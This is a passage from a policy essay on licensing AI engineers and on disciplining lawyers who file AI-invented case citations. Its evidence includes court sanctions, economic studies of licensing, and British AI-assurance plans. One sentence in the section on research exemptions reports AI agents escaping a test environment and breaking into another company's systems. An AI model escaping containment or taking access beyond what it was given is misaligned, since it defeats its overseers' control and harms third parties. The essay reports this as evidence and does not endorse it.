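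Sharma concedes that this could take years. If the first standards took as long as the psychiatrists' manual, a developer that released a major model every 110 days would release about 20 in the meantime. Sharma (2023) replies in *Setting a Higher Bar*, a shorter version of the argument, that professions begin with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. For example, a rule that nobody may be the only tester of their own filter would take an afternoon to write.

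### Does the field need settled standards first?

One objection to licensing is that a board can't enforce standards that don't exist. Sharma attributes a version of this objection to the law professor Bryan Choi, and answers that a young field without agreed standards is the kind that needs licensing, because a board would force it to agree on some. But in *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi thinks that unsettled science is a reason to treat people as professionals. He instead doubts that the science of AI will stay unsettled for long.

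The argument turns on how a court decides whether someone was careless. Suppose the email assistant forwards a customer's medical letter to a stranger, and the customer sues. Suppose also that most competent developers release assistants with failure rates of around 12%. The court could apply any of three rules:

- **Customary care**, the malpractice rule for doctors, asks whether the engineer did what competent colleagues do. The engineer would probably win, even if the jury thought 12% was reckless.
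- **Reasonable care**, the ordinary negligence rule, lets the jury decide that the whole industry is careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that could have warned of a storm, although most tugs did not carry them.
- **Strict liability** makes the company pay however careful it was.

Choi would use the malpractice rule only for work that meets three conditions: uncertain science forces practitioners to rely on judgment, some bad results are unavoidable even with competent work, and society needs the service anyway. Surgery meets all three, and Choi has argued that ordinary software development does too.

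Choi finds the case of AI less clear-cut. Engineers still choose many settings by trial and error, and harm is unavoidable. But they mostly reuse existing software and make fewer design decisions than ordinary programmers, and their error rates are easier to measure. Experts might therefore come to agree on what good work looks like, and a jury could then decide whether an engineer had taken reasonable care. Choi also thought in 2024 that society did not yet depend on AI. He compared it to early aviation, when American law treated flying as so dangerous that airlines had to pay for crashes regardless of fault. He recommends strict liability for now and a later move to one of the other rules.

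Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether courts will apply the malpractice rule to an unlicensed occupation. Sharma says they won't, and several American decisions support this. Choi calls licences "neither sufficient nor necessary", since courts were applying the rule to doctors before medicine had much formal regulation.

Sharma is right that a board could speed up the writing of standards. But engineers who write them in the middle of a race might write lenient ones, and the malpractice rule would then protect everyone who followed them. A Jotwell review of Choi's article notes that developers may face far greater liability under reasonable care. The proposals would work better together. Strict liability would make the company pay the customer, and the licensing board would decide whether the engineer could continue to practise.

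Standards also go out of date. A working group on AI at the Engineering Council, which sets the standards for chartered engineers in Britain, advised against naming AI in the required competences and learning outcomes because the wording would soon be obsolete. The group said that commentary within the standards, or separate guidance, could mention AI instead. An AI licensing board could similarly put a few lasting duties in its binding rules and the test methods in guidance that it could revise every few months. However, engineers would then find it harder to know which guidance they could lose their licence for ignoring.

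### The BCS version and the Post Office

BCS's 2024 paper *Living with AI and emerging technologies* makes a similar case for Britain, calling for people in high-stakes technology roles to meet shared standards "as licenced professionals". But its formal recommendation is that they be "registered", and it doesn't say that working without registration should be illegal. In Business Biscuit's *Whistleblowing and professional licenses are key to preventing the 'AI version'*, Rashik Parmar, then BCS's chief executive, compared the idea to the register from which doctors can be struck off.

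Before that year's general election, BCS extended the proposal to senior managers. According to ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors*, it wanted technology leaders in fields such as health and defence to hold chartered status, much as accountants do. BCS awards chartered status after assessing a person's competence, and can withdraw it. The status would work as a licence only if the law or employers required it.

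BCS based its argument largely on the Horizon scandal, in which prosecutors relied on faulty data from the Horizon software against more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 (BBC, 2024). BCS said a register and a code of ethics would make a similar scandal involving AI less likely.

The case of Gareth Jenkins, the engineer who defended Horizon in court, suggests otherwise. He was a BCS member, held chartered titles and was one of about 100 "Distinguished Engineers" among his company's 6,000 to 7,000 technical staff, according to his witness statement, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published. He would almost certainly have qualified for the licence BCS has in mind.

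Discipline might still have helped if somebody had complained and BCS had acted quickly. But *How we risk learning the wrong lessons from the Horizon IT scandal*, a HackerNoon article by a critic of BCS, reports that BCS said in February 2024 that it "is not a regulatory body" and would consider disciplining members only after the inquiry and other legal proceedings ended. BCS had some reason to wait, since police were investigating Jenkins, who had not been charged by June 2024. But a board that waits for the courts can't protect the public in the meantime. The same critic points out that the lawyers who brought the prosecutions already belonged to a licensed profession.

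BCS's 2023 survey of 1,304 members better supports its other recommendation, safer ways to report wrongdoing. When asked how their employer had helped with an ethical problem, 41% of those who answered said they got no support. Of those, 13% had left their jobs, faced disciplinary action or been threatened with dismissal. A licence might give such people a stronger reason to refuse, but they would also need legal protection if they did.

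### What the public wants, and what BCS would gain

YouGov's survey for BCS, which polled 2,202 UK adults on 6 and 7 August 2025, also asked about compulsory registration. *Trustworthy Technology* (BCS, 2025) reports that 85% agreed that registration and an independent code of conduct should be compulsory for IT professionals working on systems that affect the public. The question compared these professionals to doctors and lawyers. For AI roles with a high impact on people's lives, 82% agreed that staff should have to be chartered or registered.

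The sample was large and representative, so most people in Britain probably like the idea. But respondents could agree without considering its drawbacks, since the published questions did not mention higher prices or fewer engineers, and the comparison with doctors made the proposal sound familiar. When YouGov asked who should uphold standards, 50% chose an independent professional body such as BCS, 46% the government and 41% a dedicated regulator. People could choose more than one, so this is only weak support for giving BCS the job.

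BCS also has a financial interest in recommending that public bodies use its register. Applicants for its chartered IT status must be BCS members, and pay £160 to apply and £46 a year, according to BCS's *Chartered IT Professional (CITP)*. At those rates, 10,000 new applicants would pay £1.6 million in application fees and, if all of them succeeded, £460,000 a year, on top of membership fees. BCS is a charity, so no owner would profit, but it would gain members and influence. A government that wanted compulsory registration could reduce this conflict of interest by letting several bodies compete to run it, or by running it itself.

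### The licence that software engineers ignored

The United States has already tried licensing software engineers. Texas recognised software engineering as a branch of professional engineering in 1998 and began issuing licences in it. No national exam in the subject existed, so the state at first relied on applicants' experience and references.

ACM's governing council opposed licensing software engineers in May 1999, calling it premature and unlikely to make software better or more reliable. ACM also withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society that had become closely associated with licensing. It argued that a licence would falsely assure the public that its holder was competent, because nobody had settled what a competent software engineer must know. It also thought that a system designed for civil engineers would shut out many of the best programmers.

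Supporters of licensing software engineers carried on and produced a national exam in 2013. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), its developers included the Texas licensing board, the IEEE Computer Society and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Only 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings, in a country with over a million software developers. Another 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES, the council that ran the exam, reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. It discontinued this one after the April 2019 sitting.

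NCEES did not explain the low demand, but the main reason is probably that hardly anyone needed the licence. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, which covers most programmers. A city won't let a builder start work on a bridge without a licensed engineer's seal on the plans, but software has no such checkpoint. Qualifying was also slow. Candidates usually needed an engineering degree, a pass in a general engineering exam, and about four years of experience, often under a licensed engineer. Very few software engineers had a licence, so licensed supervisors were hard to find.

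Sharma's proposal would avoid most of these problems by making the licence compulsory for commercial work, provided Congress did not copy the exemption for employees. The exam's failure is a worse sign for voluntary chartered status, which engineers have little reason to seek unless employers or customers ask for it.

### What licences do in other occupations

Economists, most prominently Morris Kleiner, have studied licensing for decades. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), Kleiner and Krueger estimated that 29% of American workers needed a licence and that licensing was associated with about 18% higher wages. Part of that difference may exist because licensed workers were already more skilled.

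Later studies handle this problem by comparing states that license an occupation with states that do not. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, found that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by an average of 17% to 27%. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated that it raised wages by about 15% and cut employment by about 29%. They also found that customers valued the licensed service more, but not by enough to make up for the costs.

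The effects on quality are less consistent. *Occupational Licensing* (White House, 2015) reviewed the research and found that stricter licensing went with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies but with better quality in only 2 of 12. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) found that new Air Force recruits from states with tougher rules for dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dental care there cost more. But *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that maternal deaths fell by around 7% when American states and cities began to license midwives in the early 20th century.

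Sharma accepts that some licensing requirements are absurd, noting that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But Sharma argues that licensing is worthwhile where customers can't judge quality for themselves. To stop engineers from using the licensing board to keep out competitors, Sharma proposes including members of the public on the board and having the government supervise it closely. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a state board controlled by the people it licenses can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it.

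Midwife licensing is the most encouraging precedent for AI, because many midwives had little training and their mistakes could be fatal. A licence might bring a similar improvement among small firms that sell medical AI without understanding the statistics. Frontier developers already hire highly trained people, so an exam would probably improve their work very little. Any benefit there would have to come from discipline and the power to refuse, which studies of prices and entry do not measure. Most of these studies also focus on harm to customers and provide little evidence about rare disasters that harm everyone else.

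Licensing might also slow AI development by making engineers scarce. That would be a poor substitute for a pause, because it would delay a hospital's dosing assistant as well as a dangerous model, and the richest developers could most easily outbid others for licensed engineers.

### Frontier developers in 2026

A few companies employ most of the engineers who train frontier models, so a board could easily find and license nearly all of them. But the same companies would supply most of the experts who write the standards. An engineer who refused an order would also have few other places to do similar work. Sharma hopes that a licence would help engineers leave and attract investors to their own companies. Starting a company is realistic for someone who builds medical software, but hardly anyone can raise the money to train a frontier model.

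Licensing could still apply to a company that moved its engineers to a country without licences, because American law could require a licensed engineer to approve any model sold in the United States, wherever its developer trained it. Similarly, building law lets an architect abroad draw the plans as long as a locally licensed professional takes responsibility for them. The requirement would not cover a foreign developer that did not sell in the United States, but neither would a national pause.

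The exemption for research is harder to fix. Developers train a frontier model months before they sell it, often without knowing which version they will release, so they could plausibly call the whole training run research. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, they were not part of a product that customers were using, so the engineers who ran the test might not have needed a licence. Pause advocates worry most about this stage before release. The open-source exemption has a similar gap, because a company can give away a model that thousands of businesses then use.

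In the Law Gazette, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman suggested a definition that would close much of the gap. They would regulate anyone who "develops AI systems in the course of business", which means anyone paid to do it, including staff at non-profit companies. They took the idea from British financial regulation, which covers people according to what they do, whatever their job title. Their definition would cover a frontier developer's research staff but not hobbyists. It might also cover many paid academics, so lawmakers would probably need to add a threshold, such as a minimum amount of computing power used in a training run.

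Licensing would also have to cover code that no engineer wrote. Amodei says that AI models now do most of the programming at the leading AI firms. Suppose a licensed engineer can carefully review 300 lines an hour for six hours a day, and a company's AI agents write 90,000 lines a day. The company would need 50 licensed engineers to review it all. It would be tempted to let one person sign off on the code without reading it, and the signature would then identify who to blame for failures but not show that anyone had checked the code.

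A licensing board could deal with this by requiring a licence to approve a system, but not to write code. The engineer who signs the approval would have to show that people independent of the developers had tested the system, that someone had investigated the failures, and that the company could switch the system off. Far fewer people would need a licence, which would limit the effect on wages and entry. But this engineer would resemble the executive a bank names under the Senior Managers regime, with less power over the budget and the launch date. If the chief executive could replace an engineer who refused to sign, the licensing board would need to learn of the refusal and ask the replacement what had changed.

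### A profession for the people who check AI

Britain has started with the people who assess AI systems for others, rather than the engineers who build them. techUK puts their number at over 12,000, with no agreed skills framework or professional body of their own. In September 2025, the UK government set out its plan to turn this work into a profession. It considered three ways of raising quality, one of which was to certify or register individual assessors, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*.

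The government's technology department then set up the consortium described earlier to do the groundwork. BCS leads it and the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it, according to Computer Weekly. The code of ethics, the skills framework and the information map were still in progress a year after the plan came out, according to techUK's *One year on*. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists another first-year task, recommending how British standards could fit those of the EU and the United States. Another group is considering how AI assurance could become a formally recognised profession.

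There is commercial pressure to finish. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* values the British AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and cites a government forecast of £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI come down. The forecast covers how much checking companies will buy, not how good it will be.

AI assessors may find a qualification more useful than software engineers found the American exam, because their customers have begun to ask for evidence. According to techUK, investors want assurance before they invest, insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. None of them can legally stop a developer from training a model, and a certified assessor can't examine a system if its developer refuses access. But if insurers would cover a hospital's AI only after a certified assessor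 had tested it, assessors would need the certificate to work on hospital systems, even though no law required it.

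## Professional discipline of lawyers who use generative AI

Law is the best available test of how a licensed profession copes with generative AI. Most courts allow only licensed lawyers to represent other people, and lawyers had enforceable duties long before ChatGPT. Their mistakes are also unusually easy to catch, because opponents have a motive to read every brief and anyone with access to court records can check whether a cited case exists. If discipline can't stop lawyers from using AI carelessly, it will probably work even less well in occupations where errors stay hidden.

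### How a model invents a case

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A citation gives the names of the two sides, a volume and page number, the court and the year in a fixed pattern. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. It has processed so many citations in training that it can produce a convincing one for a decision no court ever made. Such confident falsehoods are commonly called hallucinations.

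Research tools sold to lawyers reduce the risk by searching a database of real decisions, then having a model write from the results, but the model can still misread them. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) cites a study in which such tools from the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Newer versions probably hallucinate less.

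A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching court records, but has to look in the decision itself to catch an invented quotation from a real case, and has to read the decision to catch a false account of what it decided. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in 2025, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false. Most of the cases were real, so a lawyer who checked only that they existed would have missed most of the errors. The example is from Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, a summary of 19 American disciplinary matters by a company that sells legal data. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law, as Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

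### Mata v. Avianca

The first famous case began with a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer whose firm had only a limited research subscription, asked ChatGPT for cases that would help his client. A brief filed in March 2023 cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes.

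Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, and the court ordered the other side to provide copies. Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca then submitted texts of the supposed decisions, also written by ChatGPT. In June, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion.

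Castel could apply Rule 11 of the federal court rules, so he did not need a new law on AI. Under that rule, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Castel found bad faith mainly because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and then misled the court. If they had withdrawn the brief when Avianca's lawyers first objected, they might only have had to make an embarrassing apology.

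### What a lawyer has to do

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of lawyers, explained in Formal Opinion 512 how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the ABA's model rules.

| Duty | What it requires of a lawyer who uses generative AI |
| --- | --- |
| Competence | Understand the tool's benefits and risks, or consult someone who does |
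| Honesty towards the court | Review the output carefully and correct any false statement |
| Supervision | If a manager, set clear policies and see that staff follow them |
| Confidentiality | Get the client's informed consent before entering secrets into a tool that might reveal them to others |
| Communication | Tell clients about the AI if they ask, or if it will influence an important decision |
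| Fees | If billing by the hour, charge for the time actually spent, not the time the tool saved |

The ABA said that how much checking is enough "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", according to a passage quoted by Vaquill. This is almost as vague as the "extraordinary care" in the code of ethics of the ACM, a computing society, but courts can make the lawyers' duty more precise. In *Noland*, the court said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted that rule six months later. AI engineers have no comparable body to make a general duty more specific when someone breaks it.

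### The English ruling in Ayinde

The High Court of England and Wales considered two cases together in June 2025. In *Ayinde*, a junior barrister cited five non-existent decisions in a homeless man's claim against a London council. She denied using AI to draft the document, but the court did not accept her explanation. In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for about £89 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client did the research with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it.

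The judges said that a court can publicly criticise such lawyers, make them pay costs, refer them to their regulator or begin proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison. In the worst cases it can refer the matter to the police. The court found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt but did not begin proceedings, partly because of her inexperience and questions about her supervision. It referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

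The judges also said that more guidance alone would not be enough. They told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical steps, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had. This moves some responsibility from the person who wrote the document to the people who can change how the office works.

One ruling is unlikely to stop lawyers from citing cases invented by AI. In November 2026, two High Court judges criticised a senior Crown prosecutor's explanation for citing a case that did not exist. The citation apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). A rule about chatbots does little to prevent this mistake if the lawyer thinks of the tool as a search engine.

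### The penalties of 2026

By 2025, American judges had begun to lose patience with small fines. That year, a federal judge in Alabama called reprimands and modest fines insufficient and instead removed three lawyers from a case. Some of the heaviest penalties so far followed in 2026.

| Case | What the lawyers did | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | Cited 15 fake cases, then deleted them but kept the arguments that rested on them | $110,204 between two lawyers; the court also dismissed their side's claims |
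| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Sixth Circuit | Filed more than two dozen fake citations and factual misstatements, and refused to answer the court's questions | $15,000 each, plus the opponents' legal fees and double costs |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi | Cited hallucinated cases on both sides of the same dispute | All four lawyers off the case and fined; two of them barred from the district for two years |
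| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | Cited fake cases in immigration briefs; one lawyer told the court three times that AI "was not used" | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

In *Couvrette*, the judge charged $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each of eight fabricated quotations, which came to $15,500. The other $94,704 covered the opponents' legal fees. The judge had ordered the dismissal and the $15,500 penalty in December 2025, and the total became known in March.

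A judge can exclude a lawyer from one court, but generally only a licensing authority can stop the lawyer from practising elsewhere. The two can work together. After the Ninth Circuit suspended Mike Singh Sethi in *Lnu*, the immigration appeals board suspended him for the same six months from practising before the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security (Mullane, 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*). The board's suspension probably affects an immigration lawyer more than the $2,500 fine.

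An Ohio case shows how long it can take to suspend a lawyer for misconduct involving AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Arleesha Wilson cited four fake cases in a 2025 brief against the city of Cleveland. About two weeks later, the city told the court that the cases did not exist. When the court ordered Wilson to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. She admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her. In October 2025 the court fined her $7,500, and she agreed to pay $250 a month, but she had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely on 24 November, about a year and a half after the brief.

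Wilson had also neglected other clients, one of whom had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so she might not have lost her licence over the fake cases alone. Fake citations alone might also not explain the outcome of the first English disciplinary case of this kind, in which a tribunal struck Abhishek Kumar off the register of foreign lawyers in September 2026. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) reports that the proceedings began with his conviction for employing someone who was not allowed to work in Britain. Kumar defended himself with AI-generated citations. When the regulator's lawyer pointed out the errors in them, he replied with an email that he had also drafted with AI and that contained new falsehoods, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*.

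The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants before it for two years after she filed a submission citing non-existent and irrelevant cases, according to So (2026) in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*. The ban did not depend on any unrelated misconduct. She admitted using AI and checking too little, but described the problems as "citation errors". The court said a "cursory check" of its case-law database would have caught many of them.

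Penalties this heavy remain rare. Social Science Space found that about 28% of 719 cases recorded worldwide by December 2025 involved warnings and about 19% involved fines. Most of the American fines were under $5,000. Vaquill found that, as of October 2026, the median sum for American lawyers who had to pay anything was $3,000.

Such a fine gives a busy lawyer little financial reason to check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a brief takes two hours that the lawyer could bill at $300 each, that an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing a fake case, and that the court catches half of all fakes. The chance of a penalty is then 2.5%, so a $3,000 fine costs the lawyer an average of $75 per brief, while checking costs $600. The penalty would have to exceed $24,000 for checking to save the lawyer money. This calculation leaves out embarrassment and lost clients, which may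 worry lawyers more than the fine does. But it helps explain why the Sixth Circuit wrote in *Whiting* that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate".

Courts also tend to punish lying more severely than carelessness. The Fifth Circuit told one lawyer that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. This is sensible, because a lawyer who expects leniency for confessing promptly has a reason to do so before a judge relies on a fake case. It also means that the harshest sanctions are a poor guide to what an honest but careless lawyer should expect.

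### Counting the cases

The usual source for the size of the problem is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions from around the world that Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, began in April 2025. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Many entries record a warning or criticism but no penalty.

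| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 116 | |
| Late December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.1 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The additions nearly doubled and then slowed. The increase does not prove that discipline fails, nor does the slowdown prove that harsher penalties have started to work.

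Part of the apparent decline in cases during 2026 may disappear, because Charlotin finds many cases long after courts decide them. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives his totals for the quarters of 2026 as 462, 435, 376, and 117 so far in the last one. These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. He had logged only 712 by late December 2025, so he must have added about 230 old cases in 2026. The totals for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

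More lawyers are also using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If 1% of 10,000 AI-assisted briefs contain a fake case one year and 0.5% of 40,000 do the next, the number of bad briefs doubles from 100 to 200 even though lawyers have become twice as careful. If judges and opponents also get better at spotting fakes, the number of bad briefs they catch rises even faster.

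Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Researchers at Stanford University found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in California, compared with almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. Without a reliable total, researchers cannot calculate an error rate from Charlotin's cases.

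Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but penalties grew harsher during the same months, and the quarterly totals don't show how much each contributed. People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group, because they use many of the same tools and can lose a lawsuit over fake citations but have no law licence at risk. If professional discipline had a large effect of its own, lawyers should account for a shrinking share of the cases.

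Lawyers' share of the American cases involving either group has hardly changed. It was 42% (114 of 274) in October 2025 and, by Vaquill's count, 40% (587 of 1,472) a year later. This is slight evidence against a strong deterrent effect. However, AI use may have grown at different speeds in the two groups, and many of the newer decisions concern briefs that lawyers filed before the harshest penalties.

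Discipline does not stop every lawyer from citing invented cases again. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the offence and then did. In New York, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found three separate instances of false citations by Steven Feldman and entered judgment against his client without a trial, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*. These cases can't show how often penalties work, because no database includes the lawyers who got a warning and then checked every later brief.

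### Who gets caught

The earlier figure of 114 lawyers' cases comes from *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, in which the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn studied American entries in Charlotin's database from June 2023 to early October 2025. Pfefferkorn read the court orders and looked up the size of each law firm responsible. Lawyers working alone (65) and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers (51) made up 90% of the 129 practices, which included two government offices. Two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

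The 90% of practices in Pfefferkorn's sample that were solo or small firms is weaker evidence of a small-firm problem than it seems, because most American law firms are small. The American Bar Foundation's last full count, for 2005, found that 49% of lawyers in private practice worked alone and another 26% worked in firms of 2 to 20, about three-quarters in total. On these figures, a lawyer in a small practice was roughly three times as likely to appear in the sample as one in a larger firm.

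Nearly all of that difference comes from small firms. Firms of 2 to 25 lawyers made up 40% of the sample but employed just over a quarter of private lawyers. Lawyers working alone made up half the sample and about half of private practice.

The comparison is rough, because the 2005 figures are old and the size bands do not match exactly. Many lawyers at large firms write contracts and seldom file anything in court, which would make large firms look more careful than they are. Small firms have fewer people to check a brief and less money for research tools, but the data do not show how much of the difference this explains.

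Pfefferkorn left out another 160 American cases, which involved people without lawyers. Such cases were the majority then and still are, with 885 entries in October 2026. A bar association can't suspend somebody who has no licence, and a person who can't afford a lawyer may also lack access to a good legal database. A more reliable chatbot or a free citation checker would help this group much more than a stricter professional rule.

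### A large firm's controls fail

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, had most of the controls that a regulator might ask for. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI and tracked who had finished. In the training, the firm told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its office manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently, and the firm had a separate process for reviewing citations.

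An emergency motion that Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a New York bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026 contained invented citations and misquoted decisions. Opposing counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner noticed the errors. On 18 April, Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge, wrote to the judge, took personal responsibility and attached a list of dozens of corrections (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). He said that staff had not followed the firm's AI policy and that the ordinary citation review had also missed the errors. The firm rechecked its other filings in the case and found no more AI errors.

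Under the three lines model described earlier, this firm had rules for the people doing the work and a second check on the result, but both failed on an urgent document. The firm's proof that its lawyers had completed the training did not show that anyone had opened the cited cases. A stronger control would stop staff from filing a brief until software had matched every citation and quotation to a court record. Like the dose ceiling in the hospital example, it would not depend on a tired person remembering a policy. Someone would still have to read the cases to see whether they supported the argument.

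One failure does not mean the firm's controls are useless, because they may have caught many other errors that never reached a judge. Nobody outside the firm can count those errors.

### Who absorbs the blame

Like the clinician in the earlier hospital example, a disciplined lawyer may be in what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The person takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact and protects the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

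A judge has power over the lawyer who signed a brief, but the company that made the research tool usually isn't a party to the case. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer used a tool sold by a major legal publisher, and the resulting briefs contained invented quotations. The Sixth Circuit warned that this risk remains even with products from "trusted legal technology providers". The court denied the lawyer the fee for the appeal but did not penalize the publisher.

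Courts often do not learn which product failed. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. If judges recorded the tool each time, customers and regulators could see which products repeatedly appeared in bad briefs. To compare error rates, they would also need to know how widely lawyers used each product.

One person within a firm can also take the blame. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had to pay $2,500 personally. The court spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The firm Buchalter escaped sanctions after an associate took responsibility and the firm promised more training, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. If a policy and a training course are enough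 to protect a firm, it has less reason to pay for controls that stop bad filings.

The main reply is that a lawyer is much better placed than those pilots. They had minutes to understand confusing instruments in the dark, while a lawyer usually has days and can settle the main question with a search. The lawyer also chose the tool, charges the client for professional judgment and signs the document. Someone has to be answerable for what a court reads, and excusing the lawyer because the software was wrong would bring back the problem of many hands.

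Courts also sometimes penalise law firms and supervisors for a lawyer's misuse of AI. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two law firms had to pay $31,100 and the individual lawyers paid nothing. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California fined Lenden Webb in April 2026, mainly for failing to supervise another lawyer at his firm who had filed fake citations. The article describes such cases as apparently rare.

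Punishing a lawyer who files cases without reading them is fair but not enough. Pfefferkorn accepts that the lawyer is ultimately responsible, but also wants toolmakers to stop overselling their products and hiding their faults. Toolmakers can fix an error for all their customers at once, including people without lawyers, who are not subject to professional discipline. If Charlotin is right that better models explain most of the recent decline in fake citations, toolmakers have done more than judges to reduce them, even though they escape blame. A regulator could hold toolmakers to their advertising and still require lawyers to check their filings.

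### A rule for surveyors

Lawyers who make mistakes with generative AI are mostly held to duties that already existed. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value, inspect and manage property, has written rules specifically for AI. Its standard on the responsible use of AI took effect on 9 March 2026 and binds its members and the firms it regulates wherever AI materially affects their work. Surveyors must judge whether an output is reliable and record their reasons in writing. Firms must keep a register of AI risks and tell clients in writing, in advance, when they will use AI.

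RICS can expel a member who breaks the standard. Expulsion is a weaker threat than losing a law licence, because much surveying work is open to anyone, but it matters to a valuer whose customers insist on RICS membership. The standard has been in force for only nine months, which is too short to show whether it prevents errors.

Surveyors' errors are also harder to find than lawyers'. If an AI tool values a house 8% too high, the figure looks like any other valuation. No opponent is paid to challenge it, and the buyer may not discover the mistake until selling the house years later. An investigator could then examine the written record that RICS requires, which would be useful provided the surveyor had tested the figure before recording that it was reliable.

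## Evidence from chemicals, nuclear power, aviation and pollution audits

Most rules for professionals who use AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. But some older industries have regulated themselves for decades, and researchers have compared what companies promised with what they did.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

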